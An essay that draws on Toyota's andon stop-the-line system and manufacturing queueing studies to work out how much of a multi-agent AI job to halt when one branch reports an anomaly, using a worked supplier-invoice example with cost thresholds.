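# Stop-the-line rules for AI agents: when to halt everything and when to halt one branch

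## How a factory line stops, and what corresponds to it in an agent's work

A stop-the-line rule sets how much work halts when someone notices a problem, who may order the halt, who comes to help, and what must be true before work restarts. Car makers have run assembly lines under such rules since at least the early 1930s. Developers of AI agents now need similar rules. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, and several agents often work on a large job at once, each on its own branch.

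Suppose one branch out of twenty reports an anomaly, such as a missing record. An anomaly is any observation that departs from what the work should look like, whether or not it proves to be a fault. The response could be to stop that branch alone, that branch and everything that uses its results, or the whole system. A fault can spread if too little stops, but stopping too much leaves good work idle. Workers who expect a single report to halt everyone also become reluctant to report, which is one of the problems Toyota set out to solve. Most anomalies on a car line are small, and Toyota built its stopping procedure around that fact.

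### What happens after a worker pulls the cord

Toyota's system is called the andon, after the Japanese word for a paper lantern. It includes an overhead board with rows of numbers for the workstations or machines. According to the Lean Enterprise Institute, a number lights up when a machine's sensor detects a problem or when a worker pulls a cord or pushes a button.

The consultant Mark Graban describes what happens next in Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory*, drawing on *The Toyota Way Fieldbook* by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier. The pull sounds an alarm and turns on a yellow light, but the line keeps moving. A team leader, whose job includes answering such calls, hurries to the station and works on the problem with the worker. They have perhaps 5 to 30 seconds before the line reaches the next fixed position, which marks the end of a work cycle. If they solve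 the problem in time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line keeps moving. Otherwise it stops at the fixed position. Most problems are solved before the line has to stop. According to Toyota's virtual factory tour, a stopped line does not restart until someone has resolved the problem.

In this design, a pull requests a stop, and the line stops unless somebody cancels the request. Miller's *Fixed Position Stop System* states that the line therefore also stops if the team leader fails to turn up in time. In Flinchbaugh's *Use of a Queueing Model to Design a Lean System*, a teaching case for MIT, the team leader instead decides whether to stop the line. The two versions look the same on an ordinary day, but they differ when nobody answers the pull, because Flinchbaugh's version then has no one to make that decision.

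The Lean Enterprise Institute's *Fixed-Position Stop System* gives three reasons for letting the line run on after a worker pulls the cord. Workers hesitated to pull a cord that would stop the entire line at once. Many problems were minor enough to fix within a cycle. And a stop partway through a cycle left tasks half done, which caused confusion, defects and safety risks when workers resumed them. Miller gives the example of a worker who has tightened only some of the critical bolts and forgets the rest after the restart. Miller makes an exception for safety problems, for which the line should stop immediately, wherever the car is.

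The wider principle is jidoka, which Toyota translates loosely as "automation with a human touch". A machine that detects an anomaly stops itself, and a worker who sees one can stop the line. Toyota traces jidoka to Sakichi Toyoda's 1896 power loom, which stopped when a thread broke. The company called the fixed-position stop "a classic example of jidoka" in a 1992 booklet, which Graban quotes in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line*.

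Stop cords are older than Toyota's version. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* cites a 1931 book on Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, where pulling a cord stopped the conveyor at once and lit a lamp in a control room. A mechanic set out if the stoppage lasted more than two minutes. Under Toyota's fixed-position stop, help is sent before the line stops. Toyota's earliest andon probably dates from the 1950s, on an engine machining line, and seems to have used a button. The company soon put the lights on automated machining lines too. If a part failed to move through a section as expected, that section's light turned yellow, which the author Takehiko Harada explains as meaning "The machine is calling us for help." This is the factory case closest to an AI agent that reports a problem with its own work.

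### Why one pull does not stop the factory

According to a popular account that Toyota has helped spread, any worker can stop the entire factory. Toyota Europe writes on its website that "the entire production stops", and Toyota UK's *Andon* describes the signal as halting production automatically. A reader of the UK page pointed out that Toyota's Kentucky plant described the cord as an alert, with the line stopping only if the team leader could not fix the problem in time. Toyota UK replied that essentially both were correct, since the line would ultimately stop if nobody resolved the issue. The reply clarifies when the line stops, but not how much of it stops.

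Usually only part of the line stops, because buffers separate its segments. The line Liker and Meier describe consists of straight segments joined by U-shaped turns, and each turn holds a buffer, a small store of partly built cars waiting for the next segment. When one segment stops, the next keeps working from the buffer between them. Liker and Meier put the buffers at no more than about ten minutes in total, so a long stop still spreads to other segments.

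Before 1990, a typical Toyota line had three or four sections of about 300 metres each, according to Roser (2015), *Layout-Entwicklung an der Toyota-Montagelinie*. The plant that opened in Kyushu in 1992 had eleven, each about 100 metres long. Motomachi, an older plant near Toyota's headquarters, went to five sections in 1994 and had eight when Roser visited. A stop in one of these shorter sections usually affects fewer than fifteen workers, and it affects other sections only if it lasts longer than four or five work cycles. Motomachi was finishing a car every 2 minutes 20 seconds at the time, so its buffers could absorb a stop of roughly nine to twelve minutes, which is close to Liker and Meier's figure.

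Part of the motive for shorter segments was social. On a line with hundreds of people, a worker who stopped it interrupted strangers, and according to Roser some held back out of guilt. Taiichi Ohno, the main architect of Toyota's production system, is said to have opposed shorter segments, and Roser suspects this is why the change came only after Ohno's death in 1990.

Other sources give somewhat different dimensions. Flinchbaugh describes segments of 20 to 40 workstations, each with a group leader and three or four team leaders, who each support a team of 6 to 10 people. The buffers in Flinchbaugh's model hold 15 cars, about 26 minutes of work at the model's pace, but that size was chosen for a classroom exercise. Graban says in Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) that configurations vary, and advises readers to look at the actual process before generalizing.

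Toyota's *Rapid Growth of the Japanese Market and Development of the Lexus*, a chapter of the company history, credits the new line in Kyushu with nearly 80 percent fewer defects and 10 percent higher productivity than conventional long lines. It is hard to know how much of that came from the segments, because Toyota also changed its approach to automation at the plant and reorganized the work. Each group of about 20 people became responsible for a complete function, such as installing the instrument panel, and checked the quality of its work before handing it on. The checking may have mattered as much as the buffers, because a buffer full of unchecked cars only delays when a defect reaches the next segment.

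All of a company's lines can still stop at once. *What Caused Closure of Toyota's 14 Assembly Plants in Japan?* (Leussink, Sugiyama and Krolicki, 2023) reported that all 28 of Toyota's assembly lines in Japan shut down on the same day in late August 2023. No andon cord stops fourteen plants, and a few minutes of buffer between segments don't protect against a shutdown of that size.

### What an agent system consists of

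An agent system has an orchestrator, a program or agent that divides a job into branches, starts them and collects their results. Subagents often do the work on the branches. Anthropic's guide *Building agents* (2026) describes a subagent as an agent that works under a coordinator and has its own tools, instructions and context window (the text a model can take into account at one time). The tools are ordinary software, such as a search function, a file editor or a database connection.

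*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave 1,000 agents the job of writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One agent led and the other 999 helped. Each had a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine without internet access, where it could run commands and edit files. The agents shared a database, which they used to claim tasks, pass notes and log finished work, and a repository that held the accepted parts of the proof. An automatic classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran. The team finished in 28.7 hours.

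Most jobs don't need anything like this. Anthropic advises companies to consider using fewer subagents because it found in several corporate deployments that a single agent frequently gave better results, often at lower cost. Branches are still useful when several tasks can run in parallel, but deciding how much to stop is then harder.

An agent's job can be drawn as a graph in which each piece of work is a point, with an arrow to every piece that uses its output. A point's dependents are all the points its arrows lead to, directly or through other points. Osmani's *The Code Agent Orchestra* gives a small example in which a parent agent splits a user's request for a bookmark manager into three assignments, including one for the data layer, and tracks how they depend on each other. In an earlier Anthropic project on the same theorem, the agents worked explicitly from such a graph. It linked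 each mathematical statement to the smaller statements that agents had split it into, and an agent could look up which unproved pieces were ready to work on. The halt scope, meaning how much of the work a halt covers, can be a single point, a point with its dependents, or the whole graph.

The drawing can be incomplete, because agents that share a database or a set of files affect each other even with no arrow between them. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that two agents working on the same files may make incompatible changes, and that agents may not know when their work affects each other's. A halt that follows only the arrows would miss those connections.

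Much of an agent's work, such as reading, calculating and drafting, stays inside its own workspace. Commit actions, such as payments, deletions and sent messages, change something outside it, and this difference matters for stopping. The theorem-proving team could take few commit actions because the sandboxes kept it off the internet. Its nearest equivalent was submitting a proof to the shared repository, where a grader checked it. A company that wants agents to pay its bills cannot isolate them as thoroughly.

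### Where the comparison holds and where it gives way

The parts of the two systems correspond roughly as follows.

| On the assembly line | In an agent system |
|---|---|
| Station, where a worker does one job per cycle | One step of a branch, such as looking up a record |
| Line segment | Branch |
| Buffer of cars between two segments | Finished results that wait in a queue for the next stage |
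| Cord or button | A message in which an agent reports an anomaly |
| Machine sensor that lights the board | An automatic check on each command |
| Andon board | A log or alert screen that shows which branch has the problem |
| Team leader | The orchestrator, or a person on call |
| Fixed position | A point between two steps, with nothing half done |

The team leader is the weakest match. A Toyota team leader supports 6 to 10 people and can walk over and look at the car, while the lead in Martin's experiment had 999 helpers. An orchestrator also depends heavily on what its subagents send back, and Anthropic cautions that critical details often disappear after several handoffs. If the orchestrator fails, everything halts, whereas a factory can replace an absent team leader. Still, there is some evidence that the role is worth having. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues,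 2026) simulated several users who each had their own agent, and found that a designated team leader improved the outcome when the agents had to share a budget.

Branches may also be copies of one model. If a worker on a car line misreads an instruction, the colleague at the next station will probably read it correctly. It is much less safe to assume this of twenty agents that run on the same model. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) raises the worry that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into bad results for the group. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese digest of that study, summarizes one finding as low variation among agents with the same base model, which tend to make the same key decisions. So when one branch reports an anomaly and nineteen report nothing, their silence is weaker evidence than nineteen independent opinions would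 be.

The segments of a car assembly line run in sequence, so when one stops, those after it eventually run out of cars and those before it have nowhere to put theirs. Many agent jobs instead have branches that run in parallel. If one of twenty branches halts, the others can continue without a buffer between them, and only the later step that combines their results has to wait. Halting one branch therefore disrupts less work than halting one segment, but it is also easier to miss. A halted branch may go unnoticed until the end of the job because it doesn't hold up its neighbours the way a long stop on an assembly line does.

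Speed is a more serious difference. Toyota's window of 5 to 30 seconds works because a car moves slowly and a person can cross a few metres of factory floor in that time. The theorem-proving team wrote about two billion tokens (fragments of words) in 28.7 hours, an average of about 580,000 every 30 seconds. No human leader could read that much, let alone respond to it. Anthropic observes that existing institutions are built on the assumption that human-speed oversight is enough. An automatic check can keep up, as the classifier in Martin's system did by examining each command before it ran. The other remedy is to make the agent wait. In one of the simulations by Paliskara and colleagues, agents placed group orders, and blocking an order until the agent had read its messages rescued more of the failed orders than running them again. A single waiting agent costs much less than a waiting assembly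 line, so the window for help can be far longer than 30 seconds, as long as the agent holds back its commit action.

Software work, unlike a car on a factory line, can also be copied. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent describes how parallel sessions can each use a separate copy of the project's files, so that one session's mistakes don't affect the others' copies. A developer can also save the state of the work as a checkpoint and resume from it after a fault. Half-finished work is therefore less of a worry than on Toyota's line, so long as it stays inside the workspace. But restoring a checkpoint does not reverse a payment that has left the bank. Toyota's concern about stopping partway applies in full to commit actions, and perhaps more strongly, since a worker can usually finish tightening the bolts after the line restarts.

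Lastly, an assembly line keeps its layout from one car to the next, while an orchestrator may draw up a new plan for every job. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run and repair agent systems, separates faults inside one agent, such as a wrong tool call, from faults between agents, such as a plan with a missing step or circular dependencies. An error in the plan can spread before any subagent has started work. The branch that raises the alarm may then be working correctly, and halting it would leave the fault in the plan. A flawed instruction sent to every branch, or a corrupted database that they all read, is a common cause, meaning a single fault that affects several branches at once.

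### Twenty branches and one changed bank account

Suppose a company uses agents to check and pay its suppliers' invoices. The orchestrator divides the month's invoices into twenty batches and starts a branch for each. For every invoice, a branch compares the amount with the purchase order and the delivery record, looks up the supplier's bank details in a database that all twenty share, and sends the payment. When the branches have finished, a final step compares all the payments with the company's accounts.

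Partway through its batch, one branch finds that a supplier's bank details have changed since the last payment. The database is supposed to record who makes each change, but it has no record for this one. The invoice looks normal, and the branch has not yet paid it.

Three possible explanations look the same from inside the branch. The supplier may have moved to another bank, and the clerk who updated the account skipped the usual form. Someone may have altered this one account to steal the payment. Or the database may be faulty, so that other suppliers' details are also wrong, including some that the remaining branches have already used.

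On the graph, every branch has an arrow coming in from the supplier database. If the fault is there, it affects all twenty branches, and nineteen of them are still sending payments. The problem looks small if you follow only the arrow out of this branch, which leads just to the final comparison.

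## What a stop costs

If the orchestrator halted all twenty invoice branches over one changed bank account, nineteen of them would sit idle while someone checked the database. That delay would be a waste if the supplier had just switched banks, but worthwhile if the whole database was wrong. Operations researchers have tried to estimate the costs of a similar choice on assembly lines by comparing two policies. Under on-line repair, the line stops and someone fixes the defect at the station. Under off-line repair, a worker tags the defective unit, the line keeps moving, and a separate shop repairs the unit later. The published models give opposite results, mostly because they count different things as costs.

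### Lost output and bad products

*The good, the bad and the ugly* (Robinson, McClain and Thomas, 1990) uses queueing theory and simulation to compare the policies on how fast the line finishes products, how much half-finished work stands on it, and how many defects reach customers. It allows for the two usual arguments for stopping, that repairs are faster on the spot and that workers make fewer defects when they can see the consequences, but still finds that on-line repair gives lower output than a repair shop in many cases. The best policy was to divide the line into segments with buffers between them, and even a little stock in the buffers raised output substantially.

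Shin and Min reached the opposite conclusion in *An analysis of line-stop strategy in just-in-time manufacturing* (1995). They compared expected total costs and found that stopping the line saved more money than making repairs off the line. In *On the effectiveness of on-line repair policy* (2001), they looked at the costs of quality failures and again found substantial savings from stopping.

Their later paper, *Assuring quality at the source with varying worker skills* (2008), gives a set of equations in full. Internal failure costs, such as scrap or rework, come from defects found before the customer receives the product. External failure costs, such as warranty repairs, recalls or lawsuits, come from defects found afterwards. Shin and Min generated 3,200 test problems on lines of 10 to 100 stations, and on-line repair was cheaper in every comparison. The average saving ranged from 99%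 on some of the shortest lines to 36% on some of the longest.

Savings that large look suspicious, and they result from how the equations count costs. The equations have no term for the products a line fails to make while it is stopped. A defect that a worker repairs at the station costs nothing, however long everybody else waits, while each defect found under off-line repair costs the full internal amount. Escaped defects also cost almost nothing under on-line repair, because the model counts a bad product as reaching a customer only if every station on the line both made a defect and missed it.

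Shin and Min have a case, citing a rule of thumb from Robinson, McClain and Thomas that a repair off the line costs ten times as much as one on it. They accept that off-line repair may make fuller use of the line's capacity. Both sets of results could be true of the same line, since stopping it can reduce both defective cars and total output.

Counting only good products combines the two effects. Li and Blumenfeld, who worked at General Motors, calculated the rate at which a line finishes good jobs in *Analysis of Andon Type Transfer Production Lines* (2005). They found that stopping does better when repairs are short, which makes sense because a longer stop loses more output to fix the same defect. They returned to the problem in *Quantitative analysis of a transfer production line with Andon* (2006). Shin and Min also mention a 1996 simulation by Leung and Lai in which the two policies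 gave similar productivity unless defects were common.

The benefit of a stop also depends on whether the next product would have been bad. Kim's MIT doctoral thesis, *Integrated Quality and Quantity Modelling of a Production Line* (2005), separates persistent faults, which spoil every product until somebody repairs the machine, from one-off faults, which don't affect the next product. Stopping for a one-off fault only loses time, but a broken thread on Toyoda's loom was a persistent fault, so stopping the loom kept it from spoiling the rest of the cloth.

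It's often impossible to tell from a single bad product which kind of fault caused it. Kim therefore compared two rules, stopping at the first defect and stopping after two in a row, in a model of two machines with a buffer between them. At the model's base settings, stopping at the first defect gave more good output only if a healthy machine made no more than about 3 defects per 1,000 products. Kim estimates that Toyota's plants meet that condition. Kim assumes perfect inspection in the model, but notes that stopping at the first defect is less likely to be best when inspection is unreliable.

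Agents will raise some false alarms, and some of their errors will be one-offs, such as a misread digit, so it makes sense to check an alarm before halting a lot of work. A missing database entry is more like a broken thread on a loom, because every later lookup may also be wrong.

### How stops add up on a long line

Flinchbaugh's teaching case, the source of the 15-car buffer, comes from a 1998 master's thesis at MIT, *Implementing Lean Manufacturing Through Factory Design*, which Chrysler sponsored. The thesis explains why a long line without buffers stops so often. Let p be the chance that one station stops the line during one work cycle. A segment with n stations keeps moving only if none of them stops it, and the probability of that is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the segment stops is therefore:

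1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Flinchbaugh used p = 1/550, so a station stops the line about once in 550 cars. A segment of 33 stations then stops in 5.8% of cycles. Without buffers, the whole plant would be a single segment of 200 to 500 stations. It would stop in about 30% of cycles with 200 stations and about 60% with 500, even though each station is just as reliable.

The formula also shows how much Shin and Min left out. Their simulated workers make a defect 10% of the time on average. On a line of 33 such workers, at least one would make a defect in about 97% of cycles, so a line that really stopped for every defect would hardly move.

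Toyota's team leaders solve most problems before the line stops, and according to Flinchbaugh only one pull in six leads to a stop. If a station stops the line once in 550 cars, its worker pulls the cord about once in 92. If every pull stopped the line immediately, a segment of 33 stations would stop in about 30% of cycles instead of 5.8%. A 200-station line stops about that often under Toyota's procedure. By this measure, giving team leaders a few seconds to help reduces stops as much as cutting a 200-station line into six segments.

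Buffers reduce the remaining losses but don't eliminate them. With room for 15 cars between two segments of 33 stations, the second segment still has no car to work on 8% of the time. Because of this and its own stops, its expected output in the model is about 242 cars per shift, compared with 280 if nothing interrupted it. The first few places in a buffer help much more than later ones, because a run of stops is rarely long enough to empty a large buffer. Larger buffers also cost money, delay each car and make problems harder to solve. Flinchbaugh settled on buffers of 10 to 20 cars.

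The result also depends on how reliable the stations are. If each station stopped the line every 300 cars instead of every 550, output would fall by 4.5% with the same segments and buffers. Flinchbaugh considered reducing faults the best remedy because it needs no extra floor space or conveyors, and called the improvement free, but workers need training and time to find the causes of faults.

All these figures are rough estimates from a student's model that covers short stops but not major breakdowns or missing parts. The Toyota data come from a Harvard Business School case study, and Chrysler had no andon system to collect its own data. Flinchbaugh expected the model to be only somewhat off, perhaps returning a buffer size of 8 or 12 when the right one was 10, but not 100.

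The model also assumes that faults at different stations are independent, although Flinchbaugh acknowledges that breakdowns tend to come in bunches. This is the least trustworthy assumption for agents that share one AI model and one database. The general pattern should still carry over to agents. When any worker can stop everyone, each additional worker makes stops more frequent.

### The same sums for agents

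Suppose each of N branches raises an alarm at an average rate of a per hour while it is running, and each stop lasts r hours. For every hour of running, the branches together raise N × a alarms. If every alarm halts all the branches, these stops add N × a × r hours of standstill. The running share, meaning the fraction of the time that the system works, is then:

1 / (1 + Nar)

If each alarm halts only its own branch, a branch loses a × r hours for every hour it runs. Its running share is:

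1 / (1 + ar)

The first expression is an established result for production lines without buffers. Blumenfeld and Li (2005) credit it to Buzacott in *An Analytical Formula for Throughput of a Production Line with Identical Stations*. For a line of 500 stations where a stop lasts one cycle, it gives a loss of 48%, compared with 60% in Flinchbaugh's model, because it assumes that stations fail only while the line is running.

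In a hypothetical system, twenty branches each raise an alarm once in ten hours of running (a = 0.1), and each stop lasts fifteen minutes (r = 0.25). Together, the branches raise two alarms per running hour. If every alarm halts the whole system, it stops for 30 minutes per running hour and works 67% of the time. If each alarm halts only the branch that raised it, each branch works 98% of the time.

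The 98% figure holds only if someone is always free to deal with an alarm. If one person handles every alarm in turn, some halted branches have to wait. The table shows the running share for different numbers of branches, and the last column is calculated with a standard queueing model.

| Branches | Every alarm halts all branches | An alarm halts one branch, help always free | An alarm halts one branch, one person helps |
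|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89% | 98% | 97% |
| 20 | 67% | 98% | 96% |
| 100 | 29% | 98% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 98% | 4% |

One person who needs fifteen minutes per alarm can clear four an hour. Forty running branches together raise four alarms an hour, so one person can keep only about forty running, however many the system has. With 1,000 branches, halting them one at a time is no better than halting them all. A large system needs more people to clear alarms, fewer alarms or faster answers before halting one branch is much better than halting everything.

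Engineers at Meta made a similar comparison on a far larger system, though with chips instead of agents. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes training language models on GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing. The GPUs normally work in lockstep, so one failure halts them all. With about 100,000 GPUs, a failure occurs every 18 minutes and recovery takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. The engineers then divided the GPUs into groups of thousands, each training on a share of the data, and restarted only the group with the fault while the others continued. This cut the standstill per failure to 3 minutes and raised the training time to 80%.

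Halting everything had worked well enough on a smaller system of about 32,000 GPUs, where Meta still got 95% to 97% effective training time. Larger systems fail more often and take longer to restart fully. Connecting the GPUs to each other took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The running-share formula uses the same r for both kinds of halt, so it probably understates the time lost when a very large system halts completely.

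Engineers can also limit a halt to one role. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a system in which copies of a model attempt mathematics and software tasks while a separate trainer updates the model from their results. When the trainer failed, the system restarted only the trainer and let the attempts continue. Restarts took less than 5% of the total time, against 20% for a comparison system, at a failure rate the paper describes as extreme.

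### What a buffer is for agents

Parallel branches need no buffers between them, but many jobs also have stages in sequence. In the invoice job, one agent might read the invoices, a second match them with orders, and a third pay them. The queue of matched invoices awaiting payment is a buffer.

How long a queue can keep the next stage working matters more than how many items it holds. Blumenfeld and Li measure a buffer by how many average stops it covers. They compare stations that fail for 2 minutes after every 20 minutes of work with stations that fail for 20 minutes after every 200. Both kinds are down for the same share of the time, but one place in the buffer helps the first kind as much as ten places help the second. By the same reasoning, an agent that pays 400 invoices an hour needs 100 in its queue to keep working through a fifteen-minute stop upstream. A fast agent therefore needs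 a long queue if a person has to clear each alarm.

Blumenfeld and Li also give an approximate formula for a line with buffers, which stayed within 6% of their simulations. Applied to twenty agents in sequence, with the same alarm rate and stop length as before, it gives these running shares:

- 67% without buffers
- 87% if each buffer covers half an average stop
- 91% if it covers one stop
- 94% if it covers two
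- 98% if the buffers are unlimited

As in Flinchbaugh's model, most of the gain comes from the first small buffers.

Storing results costs almost nothing, but a long queue can be worse than a short one if nobody has checked the results in it. Kim and Gershwin (2005), in *Integrated quality and quantity modeling of a production line*, studied two machines where the first makes the defects and only the second inspects for them. In some cases a larger buffer between the machines reduced the output of good parts, because more bad parts piled up before the inspection caught the first one. Waiting results can also go out of date. A supplier's bank details may be right when an agent matches the invoice and wrong an hour later when another agent pays it.

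A company can also deliberately hold work in a queue. *Measuring the Impact of a Delay Buffer on Quality Costs* models an unreliable machine whose output must wait before it moves on. Inspectors check only some of the items. When they find that the machine has gone wrong, they stop the line and examine all the unchecked items still waiting, which lowers the cost of later repairs and warranty claims. The computations suggest that such a buffer can significantly reduce total expected costs.

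For agents, the natural place for a delay buffer is just before a commit action. Suppose each payment waits an hour before it leaves the bank. When a branch reports the changed account, someone can still check the payments that all twenty branches prepared in the past hour. But every payment arrives an hour later, even on days when nothing goes wrong.

### What the running share leaves out

Removing a branch from the work and bringing it back also takes time. *A Decision Tool for Assembly Line Breakdown Action* (Shin, Ram and colleagues, 2004; sponsored by the General Motors Foundation) simulates a line that splits into two parallel lanes. Units must leave in the order they entered. When a station fails, the managers can close its lane, stop the whole line, or skip the station and finish its work by hand further down the line, which is slow.

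For a 30-minute repair, closing the lane reduced output by 42 to 62 units, depending on the station. Stopping the whole line would have reduced it by about 43, judging by the line's normal pace. Closing one lane was therefore no better than a full stop and usually worse, because the line lost output while the lane emptied and again while it refilled. For a 90-minute repair, closing the lane reduced output by 84 to 105 units, while a full stop would have reduced it by roughly 130. Skipping the station was better than closing the lane for some stations and worse for others.

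An agent branch that has been idle for an hour may likewise need to find out what the other branches have done and whether the database has changed. Salpekar and colleagues solved this problem for GPUs by letting the recovering group copy the current state of the model from the healthy groups while those kept training. The recovering group contributes nothing to that one step, and afterwards all groups hold the same model. Agents that exchange notes and files will rarely be able to catch up so neatly, so the formula may underestimate the loss from a short halt of one branch.

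The running share also leaves out the effect on deadlines, because it is an average and the final comparison of payments has to wait for the slowest branch. Suppose each of the twenty branches has ten hours of work, with alarms as before. A typical branch has one stop, but the branch with the most stops will probably have about three, so the final step starts about 48 minutes late. That delay is longer than a reader might expect from a running share of 98%, but much shorter than the five hours that halting everything at each alarm would add.

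Toyota builds such delays into its plans. In Flinchbaugh's example, a plant needs a car every 60 seconds and expects to run 95% of the time, so it designs the work for a 57-second cycle. A company that wants its agents to stop for anomalies can do the same by starting the job earlier.

A system can also keep running without making useful progress. In *FailBench*, Aljbab and Barrak (2026) deliberately crashed workers in several kinds of training system on eight GPUs. Six configurations halted completely when one worker crashed. In another, where workers share results only with their neighbours, the remaining workers processed 17.9% more data per second after a crash, but the model did not learn measurably faster than in a run without a fault. If nineteen branches of the invoice job kept paying from a corrupted database, the running share would be high, but someone would have to redo their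 work.

The formula's most serious omission is the harm from defects that spread. When a GPU crashes, the engineers know at once. But 37 of the interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues recorded on the 32,000-GPU system came from numerical errors or silently corrupted data. The engineers traced them to just seven machines, and finding the causes took from several hours to several days. A fault like that can pass on bad results for a long time before anyone raises an alarm.

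In the invoice case, if all twenty branches halt for fifteen minutes, the other nineteen lose a combined 4 hours and 45 minutes of running time. Most of that loss is delay, since a waiting agent uses little computing, and the branches can catch up later in the day. If they kept running for those fifteen minutes, they could send many payments to accounts that someone has altered, and the company might not get that money back.

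## When to halt one branch and when to halt everything

When a branch reports the changed bank account, nobody yet knows how far the problem reaches. The table lists five halt scopes the company can choose from, ordered from narrowest to widest.

| Halt scope | What stops in the invoice job |
|---|---|
| The step | The payment to that one supplier, while the branch goes on to its next invoice |
| The branch | Every remaining payment in that batch |
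| The branch with its dependents | That batch and any work that uses its results, such as the final comparison |
| Every branch that shares a resource with it | All twenty batches, because they read the same supplier database |
| The whole system | All twenty batches, the orchestrator and any other job the company's agents are doing |

Software can halt a branch and its dependents just by following the arrows on the graph. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives an example with 17 agents, one of which fails. Two agents use its output directly and four more depend on it indirectly, so those six stop and the other ten continue. One of the six stops even though it also has healthy inputs.

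A fault in a shared resource requires a different search, starting from the resource and finding everything that relies on it. *SCOPE-DT* (2026) describes a controller that does this for digital twins (software models of physical equipment). When a shared dependency becomes invalid, the controller finds every action that needs it, directly or through other steps, and checks whether the action's requirements still hold. An action that can use either of two data sources may continue if one is still valid.

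### The case for each extreme

A company could avoid the choice by halting everything at every alarm. Nobody knows the cause when an alarm comes in, so nobody can be sure which branches are safe. Idle agents also cost very little compared with a payment to a thief, which the company may never recover.

The system could also halt only the branch that raised the alarm, on the grounds that most faults are local. Stopping every branch for a local fault wastes good work, and people who often see the whole system stop for nothing may learn to ignore alarms.

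The cause is unknown at first, but it may be possible to narrow it down quickly. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) disabled one agent's function in a workflow and then tried to identify that agent. When they chose the agent whose own work had changed most, they were right 43% of the time. When they allowed for the decline each agent had inherited from earlier ones, they were right 77% of the time, and the false positive rate fell from 23% to 5%. Their method needs a normal run of the same task for comparison, which a company may not have for this month's invoices.

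The risk of irreversible damage is a good reason to stop payments, but not to stop work that stays inside an agent's workspace, such as matching invoices with orders. Halting one agent wastes little time, but at the alarm rate assumed earlier, twenty branches that all halt at every alarm work only 67% of the time.

Most faults probably start in one place. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls anomalies inside a single agent the most common kind, but gives no counts. A study cited in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, found that about one failure in three came from poor coordination between agents.

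But rare faults can cause most of the damage if they affect many agents. Yu and colleagues gave agents questions that require facts from several documents, and planted a factual error either in one agent's input or in the input that all the agents shared. Averaged over six ways of organizing the agents, an error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, while a shared error lowered it by 16 to 27. The most capable of the three models gave the best answers without planted errors, but it lost 21 to 33 points when the error was shared.

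A shared error was therefore roughly seven times as harmful as an error confined to one branch. At that ratio, shared errors would cause half of the total damage even if only one error in eight were shared. A company that always halts only one branch would be right about most alarms but could still suffer most of the avoidable losses.

The evidence that total halts teach people to ignore alarms is less direct. Toyota's workers hesitated to pull a cord that stopped everyone, and Reid and colleagues warn that repeated approval requests tire reviewers until they approve by reflex. Someone who has to restart twenty branches after every false alarm could easily fall into the same habit.

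### Narrow and wide halts in a running service

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compared several halt scopes in a smart-home service. A planning agent writes a schedule for the devices. An assistant reads the schedule, answers users' questions and switches a lamp. A separate automation agent controls two other devices and never reads the schedule. The researchers corrupted one entry in the schedule and raised the alarm either before the assistant read it or 15 seconds after the assistant started work.

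The table gives the average results for the late alarm.

| Response to the late alarm | Faulty lamp commands that still went through | Commands from the healthy automation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 13 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 10 |
| Cut off the faulty agent's future messages | 11 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team, including the assistant | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 0 |
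| Halt only the work that the bad data had reached | 0 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule achieved nothing because the assistant had already read it, and its memory carried the error into every later conversation. With the early alarm, blocking the schedule was the best available response. It prevented every faulty command, and all 45 of the assistant's answers were correct.

The selective halt and stopping the team both look ideal in the table. By the time of the late alarm, the bad data had reached everything the assistant was doing, so the team had no healthy work left to save. The selective method had a clearer advantage in the paper's wider tests, where it kept 68 to 96 percentage points more of the healthy work than other methods that let no faulty action through.

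Those tests also show how quickly a narrow halt becomes too narrow. When a late alarm came, the fault had already reached a median of 48% of the tasks it would eventually reach. Of the 76 harmful actions that a halt could still prevent at that point, only 1 had been issued and was waiting in a queue. The rest would come from work that had not yet run, so cancelling the queue would not have stopped them.

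Airlock can halt selectively only if it records everything each agent reads, so all messages and outside actions have to pass through its software. If an agent doesn't declare which inputs it used, Airlock treats all of them as used. Someone also has to identify the faulty output before tracing can start. The invoice company has an unexplained change with three possible causes, so it has to decide what to halt based on how likely each cause is.

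### Weighing the halt of each branch

Consider one other branch during the T hours it takes to diagnose the problem. Let q be the chance that the fault affects this branch, and L the loss per hour if it is affected and keeps running. Let c be the cost per hour of leaving it idle, and r the cost of restarting it.

If the branch keeps running, the expected loss is qLT. If it halts, the cost is cT + r, whether or not the fault had reached it. It should therefore halt when:

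qLT > cT + r

Dividing both sides by LT gives the lowest value of q that justifies a halt:

q > c/L + r/(LT)

These figures for the invoice job are invented. An affected branch loses $2,000 an hour in payments to the wrong accounts. An idle branch costs $100 an hour, the diagnosis takes half an hour, and each restart costs $50. Halting a branch therefore costs $100, and letting an affected one run costs $1,000, so the threshold is q = 0.1.

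Suppose another branch pays deposits on new orders, using bank details the first branch looked up. It will probably be affected if those details are wrong, so its q is 0.9. The other nineteen invoice branches don't use the first branch's results. If past records show that only one such change in fifty came from a database-wide fault, their q is 0.02.

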